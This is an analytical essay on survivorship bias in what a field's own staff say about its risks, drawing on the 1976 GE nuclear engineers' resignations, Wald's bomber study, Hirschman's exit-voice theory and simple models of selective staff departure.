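# When worried insiders leave: survivorship bias in what a field's own staff say about its risks

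## The claim that worried insiders leave and the confident remain

People often ask those who build a technology how dangerous it is, because reactor engineers, weapons designers and AI researchers know things about their work that outsiders can't easily learn. But a survey of these insiders usually counts only the people who still have the job. If staff who grow alarmed tend to quit or lose their standing, those left to answer will be calmer than the original group, even if the technology is no safer. This would be survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members who are still there to observe.

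The nuclear industry had an argument of this kind in 1976. On 2 February, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, three middle managers whose work was closely tied to plant safety, resigned from General Electric's nuclear energy division in San Jose, California. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, Hubbard had designed control rooms and dealt with government regulators, Minor was responsible for control and safety systems, and Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed radiation-containment devices. They told the press that they would work full time for Proposition 15, a measure on California's June ballot to curb new reactor construction in the state.

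In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) told his manager that reactors and nuclear weapons had become "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". He did not believe that the industry could prevent major accidents or sabotage, and he objected to burdening thousands of generations with the waste from 30 years of power. He had been shaken by a fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where he had worked on the reactor and the control room. His son Mark later told Guernica that an employee looking for leaks with a candle had set fire to the electrical system, and that the fire disabled the backups too because the builders had run all the wires through one tunnel.

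Bridenbaugh's complaint was more specific. The three testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 18 February, and the Michigan Daily ran a wire report of their testimony, *Scientists slam nuclear plants* (1976). Since the previous July, they had disliked how GE and 16 utilities were handling a problem with the containment, the structure meant to hold in radiation if a reactor loses its cooling. About 20 reactors had this system.

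GE officials answered by pointing to the hundreds of people in the industry who believed that engineers could design reactors to run safely, Time reported. There very likely were hundreds who believed this. But three alarmed people left between 1 and 3 February, so the confident made up a slightly larger share of the remaining staff, even though nobody had changed their mind and no reactor had become safer. Three departures among hundreds of people hardly change the average opinion, and the size of the effect in general depends on how unequally worried and confident staff leave. The reply is still flawed, because officials could have given it just as easily after thirty resignations.

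The officials also gave no figure for doubters who had stayed in their jobs. Minor wrote that others in the industry shared his concerns, and he complained that opponents of the ballot measure were playing on people's fears for their jobs.

The three engineers' decision to resign involved more than weighing the evidence. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian organisation that tried to instil in its members a reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes and discussions might have "sensitized" them to the hazards of nuclear plants. They decided in December to resign but delayed the announcement. James Burch, another member and the president of Project Survival, a group campaigning for the ballot measure, helped them arrange it for the greatest effect. According to Time, they made no new arguments at the press conference. A GE spokesman denied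 that they had ever brought their managers "any broad concern" about nuclear power or their own jobs.

The engineers said they had told their superiors, which GE denied. In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, they claimed to have tried voice (complaint from within) before exit (leaving). The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group that had worked with Bridenbaugh for years, went further in its 2025 obituary, *In Memoriam*, than he did at the time. It wrote that he tried to get GE, the regulator and the utilities to deal with the containment problem, and resigned after he failed. This is a friend's account, written half a century later, but it doesn't strictly contradict GE's. Bridenbaugh could have pressed a complaint about one containment design without ever telling a manager that he doubted nuclear power as such, and the words "broad concern" leave room for that.

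### What the returning aircraft left out

The usual illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Abraham Wald studied damage to bombers for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) gives an example with invented data, in which 359 of 400 planes return from a mission with 202 hits between them. The engines make up 27% of the planes' area but took only 19% of those hits, while the fuselage makes up 35% of the area and took 39%. If enemy fire lands evenly over the whole plane, the missing engine hits must be on the planes that crashed.

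Wald estimated a plane's chance of surviving a hit to a particular part. In his example, a plane hit once has an 85% chance of surviving. He multiplied that figure by the part's share of the hits on returning planes and divided by its share of the plane's area. For the engines this gives 0.85 × 0.193 ÷ 0.269, or about 61%. A single hit to the engines therefore brings the plane down 39% of the time, compared with 5% for the fuselage. Putting armour where the returning planes had the most holes would have protected the wrong part.

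In the popular version, Wald says this to a roomful of officers who are about to armour the fuselage. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the scene; the wartime memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about armour. But the reasoning is Wald's. W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of the group, later recalled that the military had leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits, and that Wald's methods started from the planes that failed to return.

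Wald could make the correction because he knew how many planes had taken off and had an assumption about where the hits fell before any plane went down. A survey of engineers doesn't supply the equivalent, which would be a list of everyone who ever joined the profession and how worried each of them had become before anyone left. Wald also assumed that enemy fire had brought down every missing plane, whereas people may leave jobs for better pay, or because they retire or a spouse has to move, and those departures are not evidence about danger.

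### Current staff, and everyone who has done the work

An insider, for the purposes of this argument, is anyone who works or has worked on the technology in question. Current staff are only some of the insiders. Minor joined GE in 1960, and everyone who joined the company's nuclear business around then forms an entry cohort, a group defined by when its members arrived and not by whether they stayed. By the spring of 1976 the cohort had its stayers, still on the payroll, and its leavers, Minor among them. He knew as much about control rooms on the day after he resigned as on the day before. A pollster who drew names from the payroll, though, would no longer have found him. (The list from which a survey draws its respondents is its sampling frame.)

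Minor's later career shows how much experience a list of current staff can leave out. No one in the nuclear industry would hire him, his son recalled, and he was prepared to become an electrician. Then activists, legislators and foreign governments began asking for advice, and in 1977 the three engineers set up a consultancy, MHB Technical Associates. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Obituaries* (1999), Minor went on to evaluate nuclear plants for the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and various states. He did this for longer than he had worked at GE. A 1985 poll of reactor manufacturers' employees would have missed him, even though he knew reactor safety from the inside.

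### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the case against taking a field's own staff at their word runs as follows.

1. Alarm about the technology raises an insider's chance of leaving, or of sidelining, which means losing influence, resources or duties while still in the job.
2. The people who replace the leavers are not equally alarmed.
3. Surveys reach only current staff.
4. The leavers' alarm carries information about the risk.

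The conclusion is that insider opinion, as surveys report it, understates the risk.

The claim rests on three assumptions, any of which can fail without the others. Worried engineers may leave no more often than their colleagues, in which case turnover doesn't change the average opinion. Those who quit may be replaced by recruits who are just as worried, or who soon will be after seeing the same things. And a survey can include former employees, so leaving doesn't necessarily exclude their views.

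Sidelining fits the survivorship argument less well than departure does. An engineer whose manager has taken away her project still receives the questionnaire, and her answer counts as much as the manager's. Her lost influence matters more when the public learns the field's opinion in some other way, such as from a company spokesman who chooses which colleagues to mention. GE's 1976 reply was of this kind, since nobody had polled the hundreds of colleagues it mentioned.

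If the first three premises hold, the survey misrepresents the field's opinion, because current staff give calmer answers on average than everyone who has done the work would. This doesn't show that the survey understates the danger of reactors, since the people who left may have been wrong. If they would have become just as alarmed whether the plants were safe or dangerous, adding their answers would give a more accurate picture of what insiders think but wouldn't help anyone judge whether a containment will hold. If they were badly mistaken, leaving them out could even bring the survey closer to the truth about the danger. The conclusion about risk therefore depends on the fourth premise, that insiders are more likely to become alarmed when the technology really is dangerous.

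The evidence on whether the three engineers' alarm passed that test is mixed. Their membership of the foundation counts against it. If the classes would have turned them against nuclear power however well the plants had run, GE lost little knowledge of danger when they left. Because they belonged to the same organisation and planned their announcement together, they also don't count as three independent judgements of the risk. Some of their reasons were well outside their expertise, such as American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa, and India's test of an atomic bomb. But Minor's concern about the Browns Ferry fire did draw on his expertise. He knew that plant's systems from the inside, and the fire got past precautions he had thought were "overkill".

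The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, William Anders, promptly asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards whether the three engineers, and a member of the commission's staff who had also resigned, had raised any safety issue the committee did not know about. The commission's *Working Group No. 4* (1976), the transcript of a meeting on 25 March, records GE's manager of operating plant licensing, Gail Ross, saying that the efforts to discredit the industry had not produced "a single new issue". Herbert Isbin, who chaired the meeting, had said shortly before that core spray, an emergency system for cooling the fuel, would be a new topic for the committee, though he did not credit the engineers with discovering it.

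For much of the meeting, GE accepted the engineers' facts but disputed how much they mattered. For example, GE had inspected 20 plants and found that six had cracks in their feedwater spargers, the pipework that distributes incoming water inside the reactor vessel. The engineers had testified that operators could not detect a cracked sparger while the plant was running. Ron Engel of GE agreed, but argued that this didn't matter much because a gross failure would show up as uneven power across the core, and no sparger had failed in that way.

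Ross's point is a good answer to anyone who suspected a cover-up, but a weaker answer to the fourth premise, which doesn't require the leaver to know a secret. After 16 years of designing safety systems, a person can know exactly what the regulator knows and still have a different sense of how much the known defects ought to worry people. Surveys of insiders are mostly meant to collect that kind of judgement.

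Later events have left it hard to tell whether the engineers were right. In March 2011, reactors with GE's Mark I containment, the design that had worried Bridenbaugh, melted down at Fukushima in Japan. A spokesman for GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy told NBC Bay Area that Bridenbaugh's concerns "were thoroughly investigated and resolved in the 1970s". An earthquake and a tsunami set off the accident, so it is a poor test of whether the particular stresses he had warned about were still dangerous after the repairs. A few more decades without an accident would not have proved him wrong either, because he was warning about a rare event.

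### Three other ways to get a confident staff

Selective exit occurs when people leave at rates that vary with the opinion a survey is trying to measure. Other processes could also make an industry's staff appear confident. Under selective entry, cautious people never join, so the staff are confident from their first day. Under belief change, people who were once uneasy persuade themselves of views that fit their jobs. Under concealment, worried staff stay but hide their worries from colleagues, managers and pollsters.

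A single survey cannot distinguish between exit, changing beliefs, selective entry and concealment, since all four produce the same reassuring percentage. Following an entry cohort over several years can show whether worried respondents left or stayed and changed their answers. Selective entry would show in the first round, provided that the survey also included people who chose other careers. Concealment is harder to detect because a worried person who hides it gives the same answers as a calm one.

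The GE engineers don't fit neatly into these categories. At the February hearing, Senator John Pastore, the committee's chairman, told them, "You knew when you started that radiation kills people," which seems to assume that anyone afraid of radiation would have chosen other work. But Minor wrote in his letter that the dangers of radioactivity had troubled him deeply since his earliest days at Hanford, the government's plutonium works in Washington State. He still joined the industry and spent 16 years at GE, where any staff survey would have counted him among those who stayed.

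## Hirschman on exit, voice and loyalty

Minor's 16 uneasy years at GE show that a worried insider can stay for a long time. The best-known theory of when such people leave, and when they stay and argue, comes from Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The book is about what people do when a firm, a public service or a government gets worse. They can exit, by no longer buying the product or giving up their membership, or they can use voice, by trying to get the decline reversed.

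Hirschman wrote the book partly to persuade other economists that voice mattered. Milton Friedman had proposed giving parents vouchers for private schools, so that they could express their views of a school by withdrawing their children instead of going through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman answered that the direct way to express a view is to say it. He accepted that exit often works, because managers learn from a fall in sales that something is wrong. But they don't learn what is wrong, as they usually would from complaints. He also noticed that exit can remove the people who would have complained.

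### The railways and the schools

Hirschman got this idea in Nigeria, where the state railway puzzled him. Lorries were taking its traffic, even the groundnuts that travelled some 800 miles from the north to the ports, a distance that should have favoured trains. Economists would expect such competition to make a railway improve, but this one kept performing badly.

Hirschman argued that the lorries gave unhappy shippers an alternative, and the shippers who minded the bad service most switched first. The railway's managers could tolerate the lost revenue because they trusted the national treasury to cover a deficit. A public outcry might have moved them, but the people angry enough to protest no longer used the trains. If the railway had been the only way to reach the coast, those shippers would have had to stay and complain until the service improved.

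Hirschman thought the same thing happened in American public schools. When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools if they can afford to. Taxes still pay for the public school, so its officials don't face ruin as a shopkeeper losing customers would. But they lose the parents who would have fought hardest for better teaching, and may even welcome having fewer complaints.

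When a shop raises its prices, its keenest customers are usually the last to leave, because they value the goods most. Hirschman argued that they can be the first to leave when quality falls, because a fall in quality works like a price rise of a different size for each customer.

In an example with invented figures, two traders can each send a load to port by rail for £10 or by a more reliable lorry for £14. Getting the load there is worth £30 to the first trader and £12 to the second, so both use the railway. Then the trains start to run late, which costs the first trader £6 a load and the second £1. Rail now effectively costs the first trader £16, so he switches to the lorry, while the second stays because the effective cost is £11. If the trains had kept to time and the fare had risen to £13 instead, the second trader would have stopped shipping and the first would have stayed with the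 railway.

This result depends on the £14 lorry, because the most demanding customers leave first when they have something better to go to. Without it, the first trader would keep using the late trains, since £16 is well below the £30 a delivery is worth to him, and he would be the railway's angriest customer. If the only lorry were cheaper than the train but even less reliable, the second trader would be more likely to leave than the first.

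### Whether an alarmed engineer fits the pattern

Exit therefore silences complaint in the way Hirschman described only if the people who care most have a better alternative and the organisation can withstand losing them.

Whether an alarmed engineer has a better alternative depends on what alarms her. If she thinks her own company is careless, she can move to a more careful competitor, as the trader could switch to the lorry. A survey of her old company would then miss her, but a survey of the whole industry would still include her. If she thinks the technology is too dangerous in anyone's hands, moving to a competitor wouldn't help. She would have to leave the field, which is a much greater sacrifice.

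In the book, Hirschman assumed that people could generally leave without losing anything, unless loyalty held them back. He later decided he had taken this too much for granted. In a 1974 essay (reprinted as Hirschman, 1980), he gives the example of a manufacturer that has spent time and money training a supplier to make a specialised part. Changing suppliers would waste that effort, so the manufacturer has a reason to complain to its current one. An engineer who has spent 16 years learning to design reactor controls has made a similar investment, and Minor's readiness to become an electrician suggests how little of that training he expected to use outside the industry.

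Big companies can often bear the loss of people who leave. GE could manage without three of its managers, and a company can refill jobs that many qualified people want. Whether a company can bear the loss matters less for what a staff survey finds than for how to read it. When alarmed people leave, the average opinion of the staff becomes calmer, whether or not their managers mind. If the departures hurt the company so much that it repairs the fault, the remaining staff are right to be calmer. If managers can easily bear the loss, as they could at the railway, the fault remains even though the staff are calmer.

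Another weakness of the comparison with customers is that engineers may disagree about whether anything is wrong with a reactor, whereas Hirschman's shippers could all see that the trains ran badly and differed in how much this cost them. The engineer who leaves could be the best informed or just more cautious by temperament than her colleagues, and the railway example doesn't help distinguish the two.

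### Loyalty and the threat to leave

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. A loyal member of a declining organisation stays longer because she hopes that she or somebody else can fix it, and the delay gives voice time to work. Without loyalty, the most dissatisfied people would leave as soon as they found something slightly better.

Loyalty can also make people slower to notice the decline. Hirschman suggested that people who had given up or endured a lot to join an organisation, such as a hard initiation, would at first deceive themselves about its faults, because admitting them would mean that they had given up or endured too much. Once they could no longer avoid the truth, they would fight harder than others to prove that joining had been worthwhile. Long technical training might have the same effect. If so, some of the calm among experienced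 engineers comes from reluctance to see a problem rather than from the departure of worried colleagues.

Hirschman thought that voice was stronger with a threat of exit behind it, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who could leave and whom they would be sorry to lose. Loyalty therefore doesn't work by making departure unthinkable. A loyal engineer who would resign over a serious enough hazard is in a better position to be heard than one whose managers know she will never leave.

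Hirschman also argued, in apparent contradiction, that people with nowhere else to go use voice with special energy. In the American presidential nominations of 1964 and 1972, the most conservative Republicans and the most left-wing Democrats had no other major party to turn to. According to one standard model of elections, their parties could therefore ignore them and court voters in the middle. Instead, these groups secured the nominations of Barry Goldwater and George McGovern. The two claims are compatible because the threat of exit makes leaders listen more closely, while members who cannot leave try harder to influence them.

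Political scientists still disagree about which effect matters more. In a formal model published in 2017, William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder concluded that voice has power only when the person using it could also leave. They gave the example of Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Because the family could have moved its money abroad, Swedish governments, including Social Democratic ones, kept taxes on invested capital low without the family needing to ask. By this logic, a scarce specialist whom rivals want to hire might get a safety change by asking quietly, while an easily replaced technician could protest for years without success.

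That model assumes that the government already knows everything relevant and that any gain for one side is a loss for the other. Safety disputes often don't fit either assumption. A manager may not know that a valve sticks, and usually doesn't want an accident any more than the engineer does. A complaint can then work by informing the manager, even if the engineer has no other job to go to. People who can't leave also have more reason to organise, and people who have worked together for years trust each other enough to do it.

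The political theorist Brian Barry had raised a different objection in 1974. He argued that people make two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, while Hirschman treated exit and voice as alternatives. People can therefore also stay and say nothing, which is most likely when leaving is neither easy nor impossible. An engineer with a mortgage and one mediocre job offer may feel she can't afford to resign, yet her colleagues have enough other options that they never get together to complain. Making it a little easier for such people to leave could reduce complaints without causing many departures. If these silent employees answer truthfully, a staff survey would pick up worries that their managers have never heard.

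### Public evils, and a reason to stay

All of this assumes that leaving an organisation lets a person escape its faults, as a trader who switches to lorries no longer suffers from late trains. But Hirschman pointed out that some organisations produce public goods, which everyone receives whether or not they belong, or what he called public evils, which nobody can avoid. People who leave such an organisation can stop helping to produce the harm, but they still experience it. A parent who moves her child to a private school still lives in a town where other people's children are badly taught, and an official who resigns over a war is still a citizen of the country fighting it.

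Anyone who fears that a technology could cause a catastrophe is in the official's position. Resigning from a nuclear laboratory, for example, doesn't protect a physicist from nuclear war. Alarmed people therefore have a reason to stay that unhappy railway customers don't have, and that reason gets stronger with the size of the harm they fear.

The reasoning can be put as an inequality. Let *L* be how bad the catastrophe would be for everything the engineer cares about. Let *p*₁ be the chance of it if she leaves and *p*₀ the chance if she stays, and let *c* be what she would gain personally by leaving, such as a clear conscience, minus what she would lose, such as her salary. She should stay if

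(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > *c*.

The left-hand side depends on how much difference she thinks her presence makes, and her overall estimate of the danger has no term of its own. Suppose two engineers each believe that staying would remove a hundredth of the risk. One puts the risk at 10% and the other at 1%, so the first expects to reduce it by 0.1 percentage points and the second by 0.01. If *L* and *c* are the same for both, the more alarmed engineer has ten times as much reason to stay. But if she decides that nobody listens to her, the left-hand side falls to zero and her alarm no longer gives her any reason to stay. It may even give her a reason to leave, because working on something so dangerous weighs on her conscience and raises *c*.

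So the theory supports two opposite predictions. Alarmed people should leave first when they think they have no influence, or when their complaint is about one employer and a better one will hire them. They should stay when the harm would reach them even if they left and they believe they can reduce it from inside, or when leaving would mean giving up most of their career. But having little influence may itself increase alarm. An engineer whose managers ignore her warnings has good reason to raise her estimate of the danger. The people who leave because they think they have no influence could therefore still be more worried, on average, than the worried people who stay.

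Hirschman gave a further reason to expect voice in such cases. In 1970 he had assumed that complaining takes time and effort that people would rather leave to others. The American protests that year against the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University persuaded him that some people find taking part in a campaign rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake. He therefore expected customers to stop buying food that tasted worse or a car that was ugly, but to complain if the food endangered health or the car was unsafe.

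Evidence on the general link between exit and voice comes from neighbourhoods and villages, not workplaces. In a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, John Orbell and Toru Uno asked residents about local problems and how they planned to respond. Some intended to move and others to take political action. Black residents were more likely to choose political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman attributed this to housing segregation, which made it harder for them to move. He also cited J. S. MacDonald's study of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that labour militancy and the socialist vote were high in provinces with little emigration and low where many people left. MacDonald traced the difference to landholding and the organisation of farming. These factors may have affected militancy directly as well as through emigration, so the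 pattern doesn't prove that emigration reduced protest.

Both studies fit the idea that people complain more when they can't leave. Neither measures whether people who fear a catastrophe stay to prevent it, and moving house, unlike leaving a field, doesn't mean giving up a profession.

### The officials who did not resign

Hirschman's main example of a public evil was the Vietnam War. He found it strange that so few of the American officials who opposed it had resigned. He drew on an article by James C. Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had been one of those officials. According to the Overseas Press Club of America, which gave the article an award, Thomson worked at the State Department from 1961 to 1964 and then for two years on the National Security Council staff before moving to Harvard.

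Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, argued that a bureaucrat's most valuable possession was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections. Colleagues could whisper that he was losing it. To protect it, he kept quiet in front of the president on one issue so that people would listen to him on the next, and there was always another issue to wait for. He also avoided resigning, because he would have no effectiveness outside the government. Unlike British ministers, who can resign and remain members of Parliament, American officials had no political position to fall back on.

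Thomson called this a trap, but it is also the public-evils argument as an official might apply it to himself. By staying, he could hope to prevent a few bad things. He would also keep his job and his access to powerful people, which gave him a strong motive to overestimate his influence. Hirschman's theory led him to the awkward conclusion that the world might need a certain amount of "spinelessness" among officials, because the more dangerous a government's policy became, the more important it was to have sensible people still inside when a crisis came. But the same argument can keep an official in office indefinitely, because he has another reason to stay each time the policy gets worse.

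The ethicist J. Patrick Dobel defends staying on similar grounds. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) summarised his advice to officials as making small compromises to achieve larger goals while keeping a moral compass, and added that resigning hastily to preserve one's purity is not a virtue. It also warned that prudence could become an excuse for ethical laxity. An official can check whether he is being prudent or lax only if he decides in advance what result would justify the compromises, or what order he would refuse.

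Some of the doubters who stayed spoke up. The White House made them welcome, in what Thomson called "the domestication of dissenters". Thomson's boss there called him his "favorite dove", and President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. They asked him to speak from time to time as the war escalated, and everyone came away satisfied, Ball because he had fought for what was right and the others because they had heard him out.

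Hirschman explained why the role weakened dissenters. Once everybody knew what a dissenter would say, they could discount it before he spoke. By agreeing to be a team player, he also gave up in advance his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

Managers also had the doubters defend the policy, because they were good at reassuring critics whose worries they shared. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, whose experience of Indochina went back to 1954, spent about three-quarters of his time on public relations, drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of clergymen, Quakers and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

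An honest poll of Johnson's advisers in 1965 would have counted Ball, Moyers and Thomson as doubters. It would have given a fairer picture of opinion in the government than a poll taken after they had left, but it would have been a poor guide to the opinions that decided policy. If officials had cited Ball as proof that they had considered the objections, his presence would have made the policy look better tested than it was.

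Other pessimists hadn't chosen to leave, so Hirschman's theory doesn't explain their absence. Thomson wrote that McCarthyism had purged the State Department's Far East bureau of its best China experts and that the Kennedy administration made almost no effort to bring them back. The diplomats who remained knew what had happened to colleagues who reported frankly from China, and this made them less candid about the strength of the Viet Cong. Later, as Vietnam became more important, senior generalists took over from the specialists, and "can-do guys" replaced experts who were growing more pessimistic. This is close to the second premise of the survivorship argument, that replacements are less alarmed than the people they replace, except that here superiors did the selecting.

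Thomson's account is one man's recollection, written after he had left and turned against the war. He was also guessing at other people's motives, as when he "assumes" that Ball felt good. He allows that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. So the account shows that alarmed people stayed and how their colleagues handled them, but we can't tell from it whether staying did any good.

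### Leaving loudly

Ball could also have resigned and spoken out. Barry argued that people decide separately whether to leave and whether to speak, so they can do both. In a noisy resignation, a person leaves and publicly explains what is wrong, as the GE engineers did and as some staff of AI companies have done recently. Hirschman considered this possibility when he discussed public evils. He wrote that someone who will go on suffering the harm wherever she works is really choosing between voice from inside and voice from outside. In the inequality above, a successful public campaign would lower *p*₁, the risk after she leaves, and weaken the case for staying.

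American military writers have argued at length about whether noisy resignation works. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) describes resignation as a "speech act" available to a senior officer when working behind the scenes is no longer enough. It argues that one person's protest can have an effect, because the public is more likely to notice a general or an admiral than anyone else in uniform. *Dissent, Resignation, and the Moral Agency of Senior Military Professionals* (2016) likewise holds that such officers always have the moral agency to dissent from civilian leaders, even by resigning.

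Their opponents think that protest resignations would harm the people who stay. According to *On Resignation*, an article in *Armed Forces & Society*, a protest resignation by one of the most senior officers would probably not change the policy, and it would politicise the armed forces and "poison" their relations with civilian leaders. Feaver (2017), in *A Cure Worse Than Most Diseases*, adds that officers can already give their advice within the chain of command, and that if leaders rejected that advice, a public crisis would rarely benefit the country.

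Part of this objection applies only to soldiers. Elected leaders have a right to decide whether to fight a war, and a general who tries to force their hand challenges civilian control of the military. A reactor company's managers are not elected, so they can't demand their engineers' silence on those grounds. The point about trust applies more easily to companies. A manager who reads a subordinate's resignation letter in the newspaper may stop inviting other worried engineers to meetings, or start promoting people who seem unlikely to resign publicly. The worried staff who remain would then have less influence and, by the reasoning about public evils, less reason to stay.

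A noisy resignation can also help those who stay. Threats to quit have little influence in an organisation where nobody has ever followed through, and managers who have seen one public resignation may listen more carefully to the next person who hints at leaving. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the managers need the remaining staff. These writers argue from principle and experience and don't measure either effect.

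When people who leave criticize their employer publicly, a survey of current staff can be at least roughly corrected, because anyone can look up what they said. People who leave quietly are harder to account for, and some speak out only later. Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold, a likely candidate to be the next commandant of the US Marine Corps, retired in 2002, partly because he opposed the coming war in Iraq. He did not make his views public until 2006, and before then his departure would have looked to outsiders like an ordinary retirement.

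## How unequal departure shifts the average opinion

The average opinion of those who stay shifts by the same amount whether doubters leave loudly, like the GE engineers, or quietly, like Newbold. The size of the shift depends on how many of the staff were worried to begin with and how much more likely they were to leave than their colleagues.

Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 engineers are worried about its technology. Over the next year 70% of the worried engineers stay, and so do 90% of the others. That leaves 28 worried engineers and 54 unworried ones, so the worried share falls from 40% to 28 out of 82, or 34%. If the same rates continue, and nobody joins or changes their mind, the share falls to 29% after two years and about 24% after three.

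To get a general rule, give each person an opinion score *z* (here 1 for worried and 0 for unworried) and a probability of staying *s*. The expected average among stayers is the average of everyone's scores, weighted by their chances of staying. Writing E for an average over the original staff, this is E(*sz*)/E(*s*). Subtracting the original average, E(*z*), gives the change:

E(*sz*)/E(*s*) − E(*z*) = [E(*sz*) − E(*s*)E(*z*)]/E(*s*) = Cov(*s*, *z*)/E(*s*).

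The covariance of staying and opinion, Cov(*s*, *z*), is negative when people with higher worry scores are less likely to stay. In the example, E(*sz*) is 0.28, E(*s*) is 0.82 and E(*z*) is 0.40, so the covariance is 0.28 − (0.82 × 0.40), or −0.048. Dividing by 0.82 gives −0.059, the fall of about six percentage points.

Biologists know this formula as part of the Price equation, which George Price worked out around 1970 to describe natural selection. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it with an animal's reproductive success in place of *s* and a trait such as body size in place of *z*. Price meant it to cover every kind of selection, and it can be applied to staff departures by treating an engineer who keeps her job as her own single descendant.

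The full equation has a second term for everything other than selection, which for a fixed group of staff is the average change of opinion among those who stay. If five of the 54 unworried stayers became worried during the year, 33 of the 82 would be worried, or 40% again. A manager comparing the two annual surveys would see no change, although 12 worried engineers had left. A steady average therefore isn't evidence that worried and unworried people leave at the same rate.

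Some biologists think the equation is useless because it is true by definition. Frank quotes critics who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the way to win is to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank replies that much of mathematics consists of rewriting the same quantity in a more useful form. Both points apply to staff surveys, because the formula doesn't establish whether alarmed engineers leave more often, but does show how much the average opinion would shift if they did.

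When there are only two opinions, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the two groups' chances of staying, where *p* is the worried share at the start. *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the staff are evenly divided. If only 5% of the engineers had been worried, the same rates of staying would have lowered the worried share by about one point, to 3.9%. That is about a fifth of the original share, but few surveys are precise enough to detect a change that small.

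Turnover matters too, because the formula divides by the average chance of staying. If 30% of the worried engineers and 50% of the others had stayed, the gap between the two chances would still have been 20 points, but the worried share would have fallen from 40% to 29%. The size of the fall depends on the ratio of the two chances, and 30 to 50 is more lopsided than 70 to 90.

Survey statisticians use almost the same formula for nonresponse bias, with the chance of answering in place of the chance of staying. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit the formula to the statistician Jelke Bethlehem and note that the covariance is hard to estimate because some people don't respond. The two biases can compound. If half of the 28 worried stayers and two thirds of the 54 others answered a questionnaire, 14 of the 50 replies would come from worried people.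 That is 28%, compared with 40% of the group before anyone left.

If the original rates continued for ten years, the worried share would fall to about 5%. The economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, call a process that only removes members "subset selection". They point out that it uses up the variation it works on and stops unless something replaces that variation. Their example is a herd of reindeer in which a wolverine kills the slowest members. They also warn that a difference in survival doesn't show what caused it, since an avalanche could also happen to kill the slow ones. Similarly, worried engineers might leave more often just because they are older and closer to retirement. The average would fall by the same amount, but their worry would not have caused them to leave.

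### Alarm that people acquire at work

Engineers, unlike reindeer, can change. Minor was uneasy from the start, but the Browns Ferry fire shook him after he had spent 15 years at GE. Companies also keep hiring. A more realistic model therefore needs a supply of new staff and a way for them to become worried.

Suppose a company hires 90 people a year, none of them worried on arrival. Unworried staff become worried at a rate of 5% a year and stay worried. The unworried leave at 10% a year and the worried at 30%. These rates are continuous, so a 10% rate removes about 9.5% of a group over a full year. All the rates are invented, so they don't show how often alarmed people really leave.

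The company eventually settles at 700 staff, of whom 600 are unworried and 100 worried. Each year 30 of the 600 become worried and another 60 leave, and the 90 recruits replace them. Meanwhile 30 of the 100 worried staff leave, and the 30 newly worried people take their place.

An unworried employee is therefore half as likely to become worried as to leave, so a third of everyone who joins becomes worried before leaving. But a survey on any one day would find only 100 of the 700 staff worried, or one in seven. If worried staff left at the same 10% rate as everyone else, there would be 300 of them alongside the 600 unworried, and the survey would find a third of staff worried.

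The survey gives a lower figure because people who stay longer are more likely to be counted. Recruits spend an average of six years and eight months at the company unworried. The third who become worried then stay another three years and four months on average, compared with ten years if they left at the ordinary rate.

In symbols, let *a* be the rate at which people become worried, and let *u* and *w* be the rates at which unworried and worried people leave. Once the company has settled down:

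- the worried share of current staff is *a*/(*a* + *w*)
- the share of all recruits who become worried before leaving is *a*/(*a* + *u*).

The two shares are equal only when *u* and *w* are equal. A survey of current staff measures only the first share, and different workplaces can produce the same result. If worried and unworried staff both left at 10% a year, and only one unworried person in 60 became worried each year, a survey would again find that one in seven staff were worried. But in that company, only one recruit in seven would ever become worried.

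In the company where worried people leave faster, 30 of the 90 people who leave each year are worried. This matches the third of recruits who become worried, because in this model everyone eventually leaves and worried people never calm down. Honest exit interviews with every leaver would therefore find this share, which the staff survey misses.

Fast growth also lowers the share of worried staff, because many employees are too new to have become worried. If the company's workforce grew by half every year, a survey would find about 7% worried with the unequal exit rates, and only 9% if everyone left at a rate of 10%. Most of the calm in such a company would come from inexperience rather than selective exit.

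### Why senior staff can still be more worried

In this model, the longest-serving employees are the most worried, even though worried people leave faster. The table shows the worried share among people who joined the company at the same time and are still there, and among the whole staff.

| Years since joining | 5% a year become worried; worried leave at 30%, others at 10% | 5% a year become worried; everyone leaves at 10% | 1.7% a year become worried; everyone leaves at 10% |
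|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 15% | 22% | 8% |
| 10 | 21% | 39% | 15% |
| 20 | 24% | 63% | 28% |
| All staff | 14% | 33% | 14% |

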